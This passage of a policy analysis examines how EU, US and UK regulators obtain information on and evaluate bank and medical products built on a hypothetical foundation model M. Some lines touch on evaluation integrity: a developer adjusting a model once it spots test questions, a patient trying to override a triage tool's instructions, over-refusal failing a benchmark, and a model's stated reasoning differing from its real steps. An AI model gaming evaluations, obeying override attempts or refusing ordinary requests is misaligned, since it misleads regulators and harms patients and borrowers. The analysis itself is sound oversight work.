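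Contract terms can be the most expensive route for the developer in total, because a hundred customers with audit rights could mean a hundred audits of the same model. This is one reason developers resist audit rights. The supervisor can require a bank to use its audit right, but it can't enforce that right against the developer because it is not a party to the contract. A product maker may also prefer not to ask for information, since it would have to act on any serious defect it learned about.

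### Asking the AI Office under Article 75(3)

A market surveillance authority that gets nowhere with the product maker and the developer can turn to the AI Office. The 2026 amendments rewrote most of Article 75 but kept this procedure. Under paragraph 3, four conditions apply:

- the authority is investigating a high-risk AI system;
- it cannot conclude the investigation because it lacks certain information about the foundation model;
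- it has made "all appropriate efforts" to obtain that information;
- it gives reasons for its request.

The AI Office must then enforce access to the information. It must give the authority any information the Office considers relevant to whether the product complies, without delay and within 30 days at most. The authority must keep the information confidential.

In the CV-screening case, the authority would first ask the HR firm for the developer's test results on foreign qualifications, then ask the developer for its technical documentation. If neither step produced an answer, it would send the AI Office a request describing the suspected fault, the information it lacks and its attempts to get that information. The Act doesn't define "all appropriate efforts", so a careful authority will keep a record of each letter and reply.

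If the AI Office doesn't already have the information, it has to get it from the developer within the 30 days. It can use Article 91, which allows the Commission to demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. But the national authority wants to know whether the HR firm's product complies, while Article 91 is about the developer's own compliance. A developer could resist the request on that ground, although Article 53(3) separately obliges it to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities as necessary.

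The procedure is little work for the developer, who usually has to answer only one set of questions. But the AI Office decides what is relevant, so the national authority can't know what the office has left out. The office can pass on only what it has or can obtain, and the Article does not require anyone to run a new test. Other supervisors, such as a data protection authority acting under the GDPR or the European Central Bank in its prudential role, cannot use the procedure.

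Authorities will also have little reason to use it until the high-risk duties begin. A 30-day limit may be hard to meet when several national authorities ask about M at once, although one good answer could serve them all.

### The Commission's own evaluations

Only the Commission can use the strongest route. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a foundation model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of Member State representatives. It may do so to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level.

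*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how such an evaluation works. The Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and time limit for access. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so that a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow to run thousands of tests.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can take several forms:

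- **Programming interface.** Evaluators send requests and read the answers, much as a product maker does.
- **Source code and hosting infrastructure.** These show how the developer runs M and which filters surround it.
- **Model weights.** These are the trained parameters, which allow evaluators to study or alter M directly.
- **System state.** Evaluators can inspect and change what is happening inside the system while they interact with M.
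- **Internal access.** This can include every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the Regulation does not treat even that as the upper limit.

An evaluator's level of access affects what they can learn. Suppose M refuses a dangerous request through the ordinary interface. The refusal could come from M's training or from a separate filter that the developer can switch off for some customers. An evaluator with only the interface will struggle to tell which, while one with internal access can remove the filter and try again.

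The Commission may also require the developer to disable logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, so far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions as they arrived, work out what worried the Commission and adjust M before the evaluation was over. But logs also help a developer notice theft or intrusion. If the Commission has access to the weights while logging is off, it needs very good security, because nobody can recall weights once they have leaked.

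The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It may choose them through an open call or a procurement procedure, or directly from its scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether they share ownership, management, staff or resources with any developer, and whether they have had contracts with the developer concerned or any other over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep business secrets confidential and maintain security protocols. The developer may object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection is well founded.

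These rules could leave the Commission with few experts to choose from, because many people who know how to test an advanced model have recently worked for a company that makes one. The Regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but does not ban people who hold them, so the Commission can still appoint a former contractor if it is prepared to defend the choice.

This route is the most demanding for the developer, which has to provide engineers, computing capacity and access to its most valuable asset, and can be fined for refusing. For a sector supervisor, the difficulty is that the Commission can use Article 92 only for certain purposes. A national authority may ask the Commission to act, but a bank supervisor's wish to know how M explains interest rates isn't sufficient grounds. The Commission's own evaluators will probably spend most of their time on cyberattacks, loss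 of control and similar risks, so even a complete evaluation of M might contain nothing about the loan assistant.

### The master file that the FDA has proposed

The US has no counterpart to Articles 91 and 92. On 18 August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed, in a discussion paper, a way for developers to give it information voluntarily. According to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

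The agency already runs a Device Master File programme, in which a supplier can lodge confidential information about a component or material. The paper asks whether developers of foundation models, and the platforms that host them, could do the same. According to Hall Render, a Foundation Model Device Master File could include:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data;
- the uses the developer supports;
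- known limitations and failure modes;
- results on health care benchmarks and performance by subgroup;
- safeguards;
- commitments about updates;
- whether audit logs are available.

This closely matches what a supervisor needs and covers much more than Annex XII. It specifically covers health care, which neither annex of the AI Act does.

Suppose M's developer files such a document. The FDA keeps it confidential. With the developer's permission, the maker of the triage tool cites the file in its application, and the FDA's reviewers read it alongside the evidence on the tool. The maker never has to see the file. If three other device makers build on M, each can refer to the same file, and the developer answers the FDA's questions once.

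Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that a master file would not authorise M for any medical use. The FDA approves or clears devices for an intended use, and M has no intended use on its own. Covington notes that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, and the FDA proposes to [test that device](#) in its deployed configuration.

 The file would inform that test without replacing it.

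Under this arrangement, the FDA might read in the file that M handles paediatric doses badly, while the company building a product for children's hospitals does not know it. The reviewers could ask the company for more evidence on doses, but they could not freely explain why. Device makers would therefore still need the developer's documents or a good contract.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that Question 25 of the FDA's paper refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. The developer would have to document its model's failures, keep the file current and answer the agency's questions, and the sales to device makers it would get in return are probably a small part of its income. It might also worry that the file would be disclosed in a lawsuit.

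Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms get devices through FDA review, thinks disclosure could set a developer apart from its competitors, because its customers' products would be easier to clear. That is plausible for a developer that wants the medical market, but less so for the largest developers, whose models device makers will want anyway. The FDA could increase the pressure to disclose by expecting more evidence from devices whose model has no file, but the extra cost would fall first on the device makers, who can't compel the developer to write one. The developer of an open-weight model may have no commercial relationship with the device maker.

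The FDA's comment period closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health care providers and device firms among the commenters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) drew on the views of both foundation model developers and device makers. It asked the FDA to judge devices by their performance on specific tasks under defined conditions of use and to avoid broad claims of "competency". If the agency agrees, reviewers will rely mainly on tests of the finished device and use a master file mostly as background.

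*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers of the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is strong when one company makes both the model and the device, but the triage tool's maker bought its model. A master file would give the FDA information about M that that company might never see.

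## How a banking supervisor judges a product built on the model

Bank examiners rarely test a bank's software themselves. They ask how the bank tested it, who at the bank could have stopped the launch, and what staff do when the software gets something wrong. The bank therefore has to supply most of the evidence about the loan assistant built on Model M, although it knows far more about its borrowers than about M.

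### Model risk management

Banks used mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses long before foundation models existed. Such a model may contain an error, or a bank may use a sound model for a purpose it doesn't fit. Model risk management is the set of practices banks use to look for both problems. American supervisors set out these practices in a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, which also influenced supervisors abroad.

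Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced earlier guidance in 2026, a model's inherent risk comes from its complexity, assumptions and data quality. Its materiality depends on how heavily the bank relies on the output and for what purpose. A tool that suggests wording for a staff newsletter may need little more than an entry in a list of models, while one that influences thousands of loans a month needs rigorous checking.

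The central practice is "effective challenge", in which people examine a model critically and get its faults fixed. They need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to force changes. If the loan assistant's validators report to the head of lending, who wants to launch it this quarter, an examiner has good reason to doubt their independence.

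### The American change of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, three American agencies issued the new guidance: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve numbers it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance replaces SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models that help detect money laundering. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026).

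The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They write that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose the bank's loan assistant gives M a score from an older statistical formula that estimates each applicant's chance of default. The guidance covers the formula but not M, which questions the applicant and drafts the recommendation. An examiner who followed the guidance literally would check the score but not the recommendation that the loan officer reads.

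For whatever falls outside, the agencies say only that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls. Consumer credit and discrimination law still applies to the loans, and the agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships covers how a bank chooses, contracts with and monitors a supplier. The agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but they do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

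On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the administration's new name for AI. The OCC (2026) describes sixteen areas an examiner may look at, from permitted use to internal audit, and applies them mainly to generative and agentic systems. Examiners are to judge a use by the consequences of failure, the power the bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight, and to give less weight to technical sophistication. A simple rules-based program that can move money may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that drafts internal memos.

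The framework creates no enforceable standards, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, but it shows banks what examiners may ask. It applies only to banks the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

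### The British, European and international texts

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models; governance; development and use; independent validation; and measures to limit the risk that remains. It defines a model's output to include qualitative results as well as numbers, so a drafted recommendation to refuse a loan can count as output. A bank must make a named senior manager accountable for its whole framework for managing model risk, and must hold the models it buys to the same standards as its own.

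M would therefore be much harder to leave out in London than in New York. But SS1/23 applies to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, so a small lender with the same loan assistant may not be covered.

EU banks have to satisfy banking law and, once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, the AI Act's rules on AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority, which writes common standards for EU bank supervisors, published a comparison of the two sets of rules. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though it expected that banks and supervisors would need to do some work to fit them together. A bank that complies with the governance rules in financial services law meets most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system, but it must still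 meet the Act's own requirements for risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

The mapping compares texts, so it can't rule out the conflicting guidance that the European Central Bank warned of.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the major economies, has tried to describe good practice for all financial institutions. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) reports that the FSB opened a consultation on 10 June 2026, amid concern about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The FSB (2026) proposed twelve practices, four on governance across the organisation and most of the others on the stages of developing and using AI. It asked, among other things, whether they were flexible enough for newer types of AI, and took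 comments until 22 July. The final report, also with twelve practices, came out in mid-October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

The practices are not binding. The GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, asked the FSB to keep them as principles rather than prescriptive rules. That would let a bank adapt them to the loan assistant, but it would give an examiner less basis for holding the bank to account if it did so badly.

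### The inventory and the importance of the use

An examiner of the loan assistant would probably start with the bank's inventory, the list of models in use or under development. The examiner would learn very little from a single line reading "Model M, supplied through a cloud host", because the bank may use M for the loan assistant, summarising complaints and writing software, and each use can fail differently. A useful entry lists the use, the person responsible for it, the version of M, the prompt and data sources used with it, and the decisions it can affect.

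The bank then has to rate the risk of the use. Its lending department might call the assistant low-risk because a loan officer makes the final decision. The examiner can test that claim against the bank's records. If officers spend ninety seconds on each file and follow 98% of recommendations, the assistant comes close to deciding the loans, and the bank should give it a higher risk rating. The OCC framework distinguishes a person who approves each output before use from a person who watches the system and can step in, and a bank may have the first on paper but something weaker in practice.

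### Validation when the bank cannot see inside M

Validators of an ordinary credit model assess whether its design makes sense, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it after launch, all of which is harder with M.

The bank has neither M's training data nor a theory of how M turns an application into a recommendation. The April guidance acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but says a bank should still understand the design, development data and performance of a model it buys. Where theory is of little use, it suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models. The guidance does not formally apply to M, but according to Morrison Foerster, the OCC told its examiners that such principles may also be instructive for generative systems, with adjustments for outputs that vary from run to run and for suppliers who keep updating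 the model.

The bank can test the assistant as a whole without access to M's weights. Suppose its validators take 1,000 past applications and rewrite the applicants' answers in less fluent English, without changing any financial facts. If the assistant recommends refusing 120 of the originals and 170 of the rewritten ones, about 50 more applicants per thousand would be recommended for refusal because of how they write. The validators should also run the originals several times, since some of that difference could be random variation.

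Within days, validators can check whether the assistant copied the applicant's income correctly, invented a debt or misquoted the interest rate. Comparing its recommendations with outcomes takes longer. A borrower may default two years after the loan, by which time the bank may have moved to another version of M, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

A developer's test results for M can't replace this work. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) made that point in its response to the FSB, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, though AIUC has its own standard for assessing AI agents and so stands to gain from more independent review.

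### Reasons for refused borrowers

Borrowers who are refused credit often have a right to know why. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender must give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. In the EU, the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives consumers the right to a clear explanation and to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness.

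If the bank asked M why it recommended a refusal, M would produce a fluent answer that might not give the true cause. The FSB recognised in its consultation report that the reasoning a model displays may differ from the steps it took, but it also listed logs of that reasoning as a form of documentation. AIUC asked the FSB to rely on records of inputs, retrieved documents, human approvals and resulting actions, and to treat the model's own account as unverified.

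An examiner can ask the bank to test the reasons it gives for refusing an application. If a refusal letter cites low income and a short employment history, the bank raises the income and lengthens the employment history in a copy of the application and runs it again. If the assistant still recommends refusal, the letter probably left out a reason. Changing the income alone could mislead, because the short employment history might be enough for a refusal by itself.

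Some banks will prefer to base the decision and its reasons on the statistical formula, and use M only to conduct the conversation and draft the letter. This makes the explanation much easier to defend. M can still do harm if it misinterprets an answer and passes the wrong figure to the formula, so the letter should show the figures the bank used and explain how to correct them.

### Monitoring after launch

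Once the assistant is in use, M's developer may update the model, the bank may edit the prompt, and the mix of applicants may shift in a recession. The OCC framework covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An assistant that is right 99.5% of the time can still tell a few applicants each week that a loan has no early repayment charge when it has one.

Loan officers are part of the product, so the bank should monitor them too. If officers rarely overrule the assistant, its recommendations may be good, or the officers may not be reading them. The bank can find out by adding invented applications with obvious errors to the queue and counting how many the officers catch. If they catch 8 out of 40, the bank can't count human review as a strong control.

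The examiner will want to see that the bank has decided in advance at what error rate it will suspend the assistant, and who can do so without asking the head of lending. AIUC proposed a list of changes that should prompt a fresh assessment, including a new model version, a new prompt, different data sources and a different customer population. The bank can act on such a list only if the developer or cloud host tells it about updates, which depends on the bank's contract with them.

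### Fallback if M is withdrawn

The developer could retire the version of M that the bank tested, raise its price, suffer a long outage or stop serving the bank's country. Supervisors increasingly insist that banks plan for disruption. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, chiefly because of fears about cyberattacks and the speed of AI progress.

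A common fallback is for staff to process applications by hand, and a supervisor can check with simple arithmetic whether that would work. Suppose the bank receives 2,000 applications a day and has fifty loan officers, who each handle forty a day with the assistant and ten without it. If M becomes unavailable, the bank can process 500 a day and the queue grows by 1,500. After ten working days, 15,000 applications are waiting, which is thirty working days' work. New applicants will then wait longer than the 30 days that American law generally allows for a reply to a complete application.

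A second model from another developer would shorten the queue, but only if the bank has already validated the assistant with it, because prompts that work well with M may work badly with another model. Keeping a validated substitute costs money every year, and a small bank may reasonably choose a simpler fallback, such as an online form and the statistical formula. Either way, the examiner should ask when the bank last tried its fallback.

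### Many banks on one model

Under the April guidance, each bank should consider its models together as well as individually, because several may share the same data or assumptions. The guidance does not cover whether other banks use the same model, so every bank's examination could go well while the banking system became dependent on M.

A shared model can also hurt individual borrowers. Suppose four banks each wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are unrelated, a creditworthy applicant who tries all four has a 1 in 160,000 chance of being refused by every one (0.05 to the power of four). If all four use M and wrongly refuse the same applicants, the chance is 1 in 20. Real banks would fall in between, because they use different prompts, data and lending policies. No bank could discover the pattern from its own files, since its error rate is 5% in both cases.

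Finding such dependence takes data from many banks, and few authorities collect it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge surveyed 130 financial authorities and found that 24% collected data on AI adoption in the industry, while 43% had no plans to start within two years. The survey relies on self-reports and gives a small authority the same weight as the supervisor of a major financial centre, so it can't show what share of the world's banks are missing from such data. An authority that collects no industry data may still learn a good deal from examining individual banks, but someone has to compile the banks' answers to discover that forty lenders rely on the same version of M.

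American regulators were raising AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October, Anand and colleagues reported, regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. AIUC suggested tracking how many institutions or business lines use the same model, platform or data source. A supervisor could get this count from the inventories banks already keep, if each entry names the underlying model and version as well as the product. Some laws, such as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), also let supervisors examine certain shared suppliers directly.

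### Whether existing bank rules suffice

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, accepted that federal guidance had stopped short of issuing rules but argued that examiners' existing tools could help keep these systems safe. The OCC similarly tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and the European Banking Authority's mapping also supports this approach.

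There are good reasons for this view. A bank that misstates an interest rate has the same duty to the borrower whether a clerk or M made the mistake. Rules about independence, testing and accountability don't depend on a particular technology, and detailed rules about generative AI could be out of date within a year. On this reading, the April exclusion was a matter of timing. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a commentary in American Banker, argued that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too quickly for a fixed framework, and that governance may still apply to it.

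The opposing case is partly that the guidance is unclear. American Banker objected in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that the agencies had left bankers to sort out many concerns themselves, especially about agentic AI. A large bank can do that, and probably already validates its generative tools much as it does its older models, but a small one may take the exclusion as permission to skip validation.

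Enforcement is a more serious weakness in the US. Because banks face no criticism for ignoring the guidance, examiners depend heavily on their power over violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. On 27 August the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule on such practices and on the formal criticisms examiners send to banks, which the OCC said would focus attention on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked the agencies to scrap the new policies because a higher bar for criticism could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. If the loan assistant gives poor explanations to a few hundred borrowers, it may never threaten the bank's finances, and an examiner who has found a weak control but no breach of law may have little basis for a formal criticism.

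The claim that existing rules suffice is fairly sound for the bank's own conduct, at least in the UK and the EU, where supervisors have kept more ways to make banks comply. It is wrong for M itself, because a bank cannot use model risk management to learn what the developer has chosen not to disclose, and rules that apply to one bank at a time cannot limit how many banks choose the same model.

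## How a health regulator judges a product built on the model

A device regulator has power over the triage tool only if the tool counts as a medical device, whereas a banking supervisor oversees a bank whatever software it uses. The device regulator therefore has to decide whether the tool is a medical device before it looks at any evidence.

### When software on a foundation model becomes a medical device

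In the US, software is a device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, regardless of the technology inside. Innolitics quotes the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper as saying that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." Model M by itself is therefore not a device.

Congress excluded some software that supports health professionals from the definition of a medical device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains how the FDA's January 2026 guidance treats such software. The exclusion depends partly on whether the software supports a professional's judgement or directs it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Suppose the triage tool questions patients on a tablet in an emergency department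 and then proposes one of five urgency levels to a nurse. Its maker would struggle to claim the exclusion, because a nurse with forty people waiting can't easily work out why M chose level four over level two, and because the tool deals directly with patients.

Covington points out that the FDA left the boundary unclear. The developer's general chatbot is a harder case than the triage tool, because the public will ask it about chest pain even if the developer never promotes it for medical use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises firms that have treated their products as outside the FDA's jurisdiction to reconsider, especially if an output could foreseeably direct someone towards a clinical action.

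A product can also cross the line into being a medical device gradually. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works through regulatory problems with the makers of real products. One of these products was a weight-management assistant. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), workshop participants accepted the assistant's general diet advice as wellness support, but their view shifted when it explained a patient's own test results. Features that were harmless individually made the product look like a device when combined.

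### Placing the triage tool on the risk grid

The FDA's discussion paper sorts generative functions on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the function acts, in four steps. The maker of the triage tool could build it at any of them:

| Level of activity | What the triage tool would do |
|---|---|
| Informs without directing | List the symptoms the patient reported |
| Informs and directs action | Propose an urgency level to the nurse |
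| Acts under a professional's supervision | Place the patient in the queue, where the nurse can move them |
| Acts on its own | Send the patient home without a nurse seeing the case |

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. In the FDA examples that Innolitics lists, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both are only information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The triage tool, as its maker designed it, directs action and could cause a death, so it falls at the severe end.

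The FDA would judge whether an output is directive by its substance. Hall Render notes that an output can direct action without words such as "should" or "recommend", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The agency is also considering a higher risk rating for products whose output patients or generalists rely on, since they are less able to spot an error.

A tool can escalate too few cases or too many. Suppose 1,000 people arrive in a day and 20 of them are emergencies. A tool that catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 980 people will flag 117 in total, of whom only about one in six are emergencies. Nurses may soon stop taking the flags seriously. If a regulator counted only missed emergencies, a tool that flagged everyone would get a perfect score.

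Covington notes that the FDA did not explain how much evidence each region of the grid calls for, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, which largely determine the route to market. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with the standard method of device risk analysis, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, independence takes the place of probability. The substitution is rough because an autonomous tool that is nearly always right may do less harm than an advisory one that is often wrong, and only testing can show how often a tool is wrong.

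### Benchmarking the device

Regulators used to test software on a representative sample of its inputs. But a patient can type anything into the triage tool, and the FDA concedes that the range of inputs may be "too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency is therefore considering an approach closer to how medicine assesses doctors, who pass examinations and then work under supervision.

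The examination part is benchmarking, meaning large-scale testing away from patients. Innolitics lists the ten elements the FDA proposed, and a maker would use those that suit its device. The right-hand column applies them to the triage tool.

| Element | A test for the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Safety: recognising emergencies | A patient mentions jaw pain only in the fifth answer |
| Safety: staying within scope | A patient pleads for a dose of sleeping tablets, or tries to override the tool's instructions |
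| Safety: handling uncertainty | Vague symptoms fit no pattern, and the tool should hand over to the nurse |
| Clinical proficiency: knowledge | A pregnant woman reports a severe headache |
| Clinical proficiency: gathering information | A breathless patient has had recent surgery, which the tool learns only if it asks |
| Clinical proficiency: numbers | A patient enters a temperature in Fahrenheit where the tool expects Celsius |
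| Clinical proficiency: communication | A patient reads poorly, or a nurse trusts confident wording too much |
| Generalizability: robustness | Testers enter the same case ten times in different words |
| Generalizability: subgroups | Older and younger patients, or speakers of different dialects, report the same symptoms |
| Agentic conduct | A version that can order blood tests has to notice a failed order and wait for approval before any step it can't undo |

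A tool that refuses ordinary questions would fail the scope element too, so its maker can't pass by making it timid.

The maker would fix its methods and pass marks before testing. The scorer, whether a person or a language model, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The triage tool's maker therefore couldn't use M to score the tool's answers, which is sensible because M might overlook its own mistakes.

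Public test sets are another weak point, because the questions may have been included in M's training data, and the device maker doesn't know what that data contained. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain test data and run parts of the assessment. Innolitics favours a common examination, which would let reviewers compare devices. The examination would need new questions regularly, or makers would tune their products to the old ones.

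Lenz is less impressed by the vocabulary, arguing that benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz also objects that the FDA did not discuss how a maker should write the design requirements that determine the pass marks. For the triage tool, someone has to decide how many missed emergencies are acceptable, and the ten elements don't specify that number.

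### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

A tool that does well on written cases may still fail in a crowded waiting room. The FDA proposed five ways to check, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

- Retrospective evaluation runs the tool on real inputs from past patients. It is cheap, but past patients can't answer a new question, so it hardly tests the tool's questioning.
- In shadow deployment the tool works on live patients while staff never see its output. The maker can compare its proposals with the nurses' decisions, but doesn't learn how nurses would react to them.
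- Standardized patient interactions use trained actors, who can present a rare emergency on demand.
- In clinician adjudication, doctors or nurses judge the tool's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing where it came from.
- A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, follows patients from the start and can show whether they fare better.

The FDA wrote that not every device would need the last of these. Sample size is a problem for all five, and the agency asked for advice on it. If a study includes 3,000 true emergencies and the tool misses none, its maker can be about 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies. If 20 of every 1,000 arrivals are emergencies, that study needs 150,000 patients.

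When no single answer is correct, the maker also needs a standard to compare the product against. The FDA suggested the consensus of a clinical panel or the performance of a median clinician. Digital Health Insights questioned how the median standard would fit with legal liability when a patient is harmed. A tool could also meet that standard and still do worse than a hospital's best nurses, whom the hospital would otherwise have relied on.

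### Why the test object is the finished device

The FDA's preference for testing the finished device matters because a model can perform worse inside a product than on its own. Suppose M recognises 98% of sepsis cases when given a full written history, but the triage tool recognises only 85% because its prompt limits M to four questions to keep the queue moving. The 98% figure is accurate but of little use for judging the risk to patients.

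A bare-model test is more useful when M fails it. If M often misses sepsis even when given a full history, the triage tool probably will too, unless its maker has added something to compensate. The regulator can then ask for evidence that the addition works. A good score mostly helps the regulator rule out one explanation for later failures, that M itself lacks the needed ability.

Three companies that build triage tools on M would therefore each have to test their own product. They could share test questions, scoring rules and perhaps a master file from M's developer, but none could submit another's result as proof.

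### UpDoc, a cleared device that talks to patients

On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281), which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, less than three months after receiving the application. UpDoc went through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator.

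The clearance papers (FDA, 2025) describe a mobile app, a web portal for clinicians and a cloud application with two parts, a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service". Patients can report their blood sugar, meals, insulin doses and symptoms to the conversation service by voice or text, and can receive their instructions the same way. The clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for changing the dose beforehand. UpDoc computes each new dose from those settings, and a change can't exceed 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise.

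UpDoc records whether a symptom is present but doesn't interpret or diagnose it. If the treatment plan covers the symptom, the plan determines what happens. If not, UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The limits also apply to future versions. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company may make certain changes without a new application, but the dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose.

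Neither document mentions a language model, but the company says its product uses patient-facing language models, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that the public record identifies no model, version or prompts. This may explain why the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices but none that appears to be generative.

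The remaining risk is an error in the conversation. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 62, which is low, and the software records 162, the dosing rules will run correctly but on the wrong number. The FDA's summaries describe software, cybersecurity and usability testing, but give no error rate for what the conversation service records. The company did no clinical testing for the application, although Innolitics traces the product to an earlier randomised trial of voice-based insulin management at Stanford.

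The triage tool's maker could copy part of this design by letting M collect symptoms and having a fixed protocol assign the urgency level. But a patient who writes "it feels like someone is sitting on me" hasn't named a symptom on the protocol's list, so M would have to interpret this as chest pressure. UpDoc avoids this interpretation step by locking, but an emergency department can't lock the tool whenever a patient describes something unexpected. Innolitics expects triage without fixed escalation criteria to need more clinical evidence or the FDA's separate De Novo route for new kinds of device.

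### The EU route

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Its Rule 11 places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, or in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the national device authorities, combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with how strongly the software influences the decision. The resulting grid resembles the FDA's, but each cell assigns a device class. An emergency triage tool would probably fall in class IIb.

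The maker of a device in that class needs a certificate from a notified body, which audits the maker's quality management and reviews its technical and clinical documentation. The Regulation also lets the notified body audit suppliers' premises where appropriate. In principle that could include the premises of M's developer, but a device maker that uses M on the developer's standard terms has little means of getting the developer to admit an auditor.

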